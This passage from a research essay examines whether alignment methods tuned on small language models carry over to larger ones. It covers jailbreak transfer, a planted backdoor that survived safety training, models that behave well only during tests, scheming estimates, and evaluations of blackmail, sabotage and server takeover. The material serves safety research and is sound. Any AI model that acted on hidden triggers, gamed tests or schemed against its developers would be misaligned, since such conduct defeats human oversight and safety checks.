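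On a logarithmic scale, this was only 20–23% of the effect of the target's own vectors. In the classifiers, about two thirds of the effect also went to closely related categories. This fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that image and text models share broad categories more than fine distinctions.

The experiment is strong evidence that models can share some structure without sharing data, but that structure may come from people. The 1,000 categories are based on WordNet, a database of English word meanings, so the classifiers learned human categories without reading any text. Vision models trained without labels did not align with language models on this measure and scored lower than models with untrained layers (0.140 compared with 0.174), which supports human categories as the source. However, the method relies on an output layer that scores categories, and models trained without labels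 have one only if researchers add it.

Controls that use the wrong concept test whether a transfer depends on the concept. When Murphy and Brostow mismatched the words before fitting the rotation between language models, the correlation between side effects disappeared. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) sets a useful standard by comparing each translated steering vector with a random direction, a direction at right angles to it, and a direction from the wrong layer or wrong source model. It counts the vector's effect as specific only if every control has less than half that effect. The harmful-tool-call vector in Llama-70B would fail a test like this, because a vector built from shuffled labels worked better.

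The most direct evidence would come from changing how similar two models are while keeping everything else the same. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks transferred better after they made models more similar, but if the models' answers also became more alike, that could explain the improvement. Rotating a model's activations changes their coordinates without changing any of its answers, so a researcher could rotate the activations of one of the related Llama versions. If shared coordinates explain why soft prompts transferred, the copied soft prompts should stop working on the rotated version and work again once they are rotated the same way. Text suffixes should work as well as they did before the rotation.

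The reverse experiment would make the target refuse more firmly while keeping its activations on ordinary text nearly unchanged. If suffixes then failed but a refusal direction from the original model still worked, stronger safety training would explain the failure better than a missing concept would. The suffix-resistant copies that Du and colleagues trained would be a convenient starting point. Testing each original model's refusal direction in its resistant copy would show whether that direction still controls refusal.

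## Deciding how far to rely on a small-model result

A team can use an intervention without knowing why it transfers, but it needs some idea of how likely the transfer is to fail and how bad a failure would be. Dropping a weak idea requires much less evidence than calling a deployed model safe.

### A testing procedure

1. Write down the claim. Say which kind of transfer is meant (unchanged, after translation, or of the procedure only) and which result would count as a failure. Otherwise a team whose translated vector fails can rebuild it on the larger model, see it work and report that the method transferred.
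2. Predict the effect at the next size, with a range, before measuring it.
3. Test at two or more sizes between the source and the target, and in a second model family.
4. Compare the result with the native baseline at each of those sizes, and with control directions if the intervention is a steering vector.
5. Run a limited check on the target itself, using tests that played no part in the tuning.

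*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measures how many training examples it takes to bring an unwanted behaviour below a fixed rate in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Canale used the smaller models to predict the number for the 72B model in advance. For sycophancy, the one planned 72B run needed far more examples than predicted. Two extra runs with different random seeds needed only 128 to 256, within the predicted range. Canale concludes that the jump was specific to the first seed. That seems right, but a developer that trains its large model only once could get an unlucky seed, as one of these three runs did.

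Predictions from small models can also be systematically too optimistic. Suppose a 1-billion-parameter model needs 100 examples to fix a common failure and 10 to fix a rare one, and only the second number grows, in proportion to model size. The total is 110 at 1 billion parameters and 140 at 4 billion. A power law through those two points predicts about 245 at 100 billion, but the true total is 1,100. Canale proves that this underestimate occurs whenever the total is a sum of power laws with different exponents, because the fastest-growing part is hard to see in small models. If some failures disappear in larger models, the prediction can instead be too high.

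Testing at one size can be badly misleading. Canale planted a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger phrase) in five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, then gave them safety training that never used the trigger. The training removed the backdoor only from the 3B model. A team that tested only the 3B model would have concluded that the method works.

The model sizes tested should be far apart. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, recommend a few well-separated sizes rather than many similar ones. They use two sizes to fit a trend and a third to check it. They also found that independent estimates of the same trend agreed well near the data but diverged far beyond it.

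The trend in the native comparison matters more than any single ratio. If a translated vector has 95% of the native effect at 4 billion parameters, 85% at 14 billion and 70% at 32 billion, a team should expect a much weaker result at 200 billion, even though it might count all three results as successes.

### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a method transfers between a fraction p of all model pairs. The chance that it works on n independently chosen pairs is pⁿ. The 95% lower bound on p is the value at which this chance is just 5%:

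lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

| Pairs tested, all successful | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 299 | 0.99 |

Three successes in three tests are compatible with a method that fails more often than it works. A single failure also weakens the evidence considerably, and nine successes in ten tests give a lower bound of only 0.61 on the method's success rate.

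Upadhyay and colleagues write that safety interventions found in small models "reliably transfer" to much larger ones. They support this with two steering experiments covering five pairs of models. Even if we count all five as complete successes, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the transfer rate is 0.55.

Pairs that share a model are not independent, so the real bound is lower. Eleven models give 110 source-target pairs, but an oddity in one model affects 20 of them. The ten successful training recipes from August 2026 have the same weakness, because their tests on larger models used only seven distinct pairs.

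The formula also assumes that the target and the tested pairs were drawn at random from the same collection, but a much larger model is not a random draw. Suppose a translation method always works when the target is less than 50 times the size of the source and never works beyond that. A team could test 59 pairs below the limit, calculate a bound of 0.95, and then fail on every target above it. Testing more small pairs would not help. Testing at increasing size ratios might reveal a decline before the limit, but it can't rule out a sudden failure in the last jump to the target.

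### Matching the evidence to the use

A small-model test is most useful for discarding weak ideas, because wrongly discarding a good one usually means only a missed opportunity. Suppose a team has 100 ideas, of which 10 would work on the large model. The small-model test passes 60% of those 10 and 10% of the other 90. The team then tries 15 ideas on the large model instead of 100, and finds 6 that work but misses 4 others. This is worthwhile if the team needs only a few methods that work. But if only one of the 100 ideas would have worked, the team has a 40% chance of discarding it, and will probably never find out, because people rarely retest ideas they have rejected.

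Small models produce false negatives partly because they lack abilities that a method needs. Canale's 0.5B model reached the target in only one of six runs on truthfulness and risky dispositions, because it lost too much general knowledge during training. Canale also cites two older results. Moral self-correction, in which a model avoids harmful output when told to, appeared only at 22B parameters. Training on human preferences reduced the general abilities of models below about 10B parameters but improved those of 13B and 52B models. A team that tested either method on a 7B model could easily have dropped it.

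Poor tuning can also make a good idea look bad. Lourie and colleagues trained very small language models with randomly chosen settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Ten random tries would therefore find at least one good setting 56% of the time for the smaller model and 96% of the time for the larger. These figures come from ordinary pretraining, and safety training may be more or less sensitive to its settings. Still, a team should tune a method properly on the small model before rejecting it, and should keep ideas that depend on an ability the small model lacks.

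Ranking candidates needs more evidence, because the team will act on small differences between them. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 pretraining datasets. The ranking at 150 million parameters matched the order at 1 billion parameters for about 80% of dataset pairs, so roughly 60 of the 300 pairs were in the wrong order. Eight methods of extrapolating from several model sizes did no better for the same compute. A team that only wants a ranking may therefore get better results by using its compute on one fairly large proxy model than on a series of small ones.

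That experiment measured knowledge and reasoning. There is less evidence about rankings of safety methods, and it is mixed. *Workerville* (2026) ranks 16 agent configurations by how often harm occurs with each of six models, then compares the rankings. For unauthorized disclosure of information, the rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. For another harm, they ranged from 0.30 to 0.90, so the ranking for one model could poorly predict the ranking for another.

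Before comparing rankings, *Predictable Scaling* (2026) leaves out candidates whose measured effects are within the noise, because any order among them is arbitrary. A safety team could do the same. A finer measure may also help. For five of the ten tasks in *DataDecide*, small models predicted the results better when Magnusson and colleagues scored the probability of the correct answer instead of whether the model chose it. A team comparing safety prompts could record how likely the model is to refuse, as well as whether it does.

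Even when a small model ranks settings in the same order as a larger one, the ranking isn't enough to set a strength or threshold. If three steering strengths reduce flattery by 10, 20 and 30 points on a small model and by 2, 4 and 6 on a large one, the order is the same but every effect is five times larger on the small model. The best setting can also change with model size. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) cites a proof that the best ratio of factual text to web text can shift significantly between a small proxy and a larger model.

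The team should therefore set these numbers on the target, which can take fairly little work. The team needs only harmless prompts to set a probe's threshold so that it raises a false alarm on 1% of them. About 9,500 prompts would be enough to measure that rate to within 0.2 percentage points. The team also needs labelled examples to check how many harmful cases the probe then catches.

Certifying that a deployed model is safe requires direct evidence from that model. The formula for model pairs also applies to individual tests. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs less than once in 1,000 attempts, a team needs 2,995 independent attempts without a failure. This result covers only requests like the ones the team tried, and an attacker will look for different ones. Small-model results can suggest what to test, but they don't reduce the number of attempts needed.

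### When many results share one proxy

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, argues that collecting many weak results to make up for the weakness of each can produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even when no individual result is wrong. The paper is mainly about AI agents that do alignment research, but much of its argument also applies to human researchers.

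Nobody can safely put an advanced model in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, probes and experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how relevant each result is. They then combine the results to estimate the probability that the model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the results share an assumption, their errors are correlated, and treating them as independent makes the estimate overconfident. For example, ten papers might each suggest that a model isn't scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, none of the ten supports the conclusion.

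Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of correlated errors: the agents that do the research, the people who review it, and the methods and concepts both use. Agents may share weights and training data, for instance, and reviewers may share blind spots. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment a developer might release a dangerous model before anyone notices the mistake.

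Safeguards tuned on the same small model can all fail for the same reason. Suppose a developer has ten such safeguards, each with a 20% chance of failing on the target model, and any one that works would prevent a disaster. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the small model is unrepresentative in a way that makes every safeguard fail. Each safeguard can still have a 20% chance of failing overall, but the chance that all ten fail is now about one in ten. Testing the safeguards one at a time on the small model would not reveal this difference.

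The shared weakness could be simple. For example, a small model might be unable to tell a safety test from ordinary use. If the target model can tell them apart and behaves well only during tests, every safeguard tuned on the small model could fail for the same reason.

Tuning five of the safeguards on a second, unrelated proxy would reduce the chance of total failure to about one in a hundred, if the two proxies mislead independently. That is a large improvement for modest extra work. But the true benefit is probably smaller, because even unrelated models may share weaknesses if they were trained on much the same web text.

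Correlation can also help. If safety required all ten safeguards to work, the chance of success would be 11% with independent failures and 28% with the shared failure. The argument therefore applies to assessments that treat results as backups for each other, a common reason for collecting many results.

### Cheap checks on the target, and their limits

Chen, Wen and Kirchner reply that the danger is greatest when people have to judge research by eye, whereas they use benchmarks chosen in advance to determine whether a fix works. A developer can also run such tests directly on the target model. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, ran dozens of trials on the early Claude Opus 4.8. If tests take that little effort, a developer can check ten small-model results on the large model instead of assuming that they carry over.

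This is a strong reply to the worry about a shared proxy, because testing on the target removes the need to extrapolate across sizes. It helps less with other shared errors. If all ten fixes are tested on the same flawed benchmark, they can all look successful on the target too. Shortening a benchmark to save compute adds another risk. König and colleagues cite evidence that estimates based on a small subset of the questions fail for the most capable models, which a developer would most want to check.

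Developers' reports from 2026 describe something close to this procedure. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) developed alignment training mainly on Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet models, which are smaller than its Opus models. Anthropic then used the methods on every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, and it monitors the large training run for the expected improvement and for unexpected effects. The production models improved, but Anthropic also changed other parts of its training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from these methods. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

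Their experiments also show why the final check should not resemble the training data. They tested whether models would blackmail people, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime when given a tempting opportunity. Training on very similar scenarios reduced misbehaviour on these tests but not in a broader audit. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users about ethical dilemmas, worked as well on the tests and better in the audit. A developer that checked its large model only with the original tests could have chosen the worse training data.

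A method can also fail when a developer adds it to a realistic training process. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* retested a published method that trains a model on stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems before post-training. OpenAI used a model about the size of its o4-mini and then trained it to reason about maths and code. On questions similar to the documents, the model did better than one trained on stories about misbehaving AI, though the gap was smaller than in the original work. In tests where the models acted as agents, these two models and a third that had skipped the documents did not differ significantly on average. The test material and the later training both differed from the original experiment, so the result doesn't show that model size was the problem.

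Anthropic got a more encouraging result with similar documents, whose benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning on a Haiku-class model. However, that training was meant to make the model harmless, whereas OpenAI deliberately left safety training out. That difference, or differences between the documents, might explain the conflicting results. Either way, a result measured early in training may not hold for the finished model. The cheap experiment on Opus 4.8 has the same weakness, since Anthropic did not test whether its gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

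Some failures appear only when people use the model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. No small proxy could have replaced this internal use, because the model's persistence on long tasks gave it more opportunities to do something unwanted.

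But limited use is a reasonable test only if the developer can survive the first failure. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, calls some tasks "unsafe to verify". A developer can easily and safely measure whether a steering vector reduces flattery in its largest model, but it can't safely give that model a real chance to seize control of its servers to see whether it would. For questions like that, researchers still have to rely on weaker models and simulated situations, however easy it becomes to run tests on the target model.
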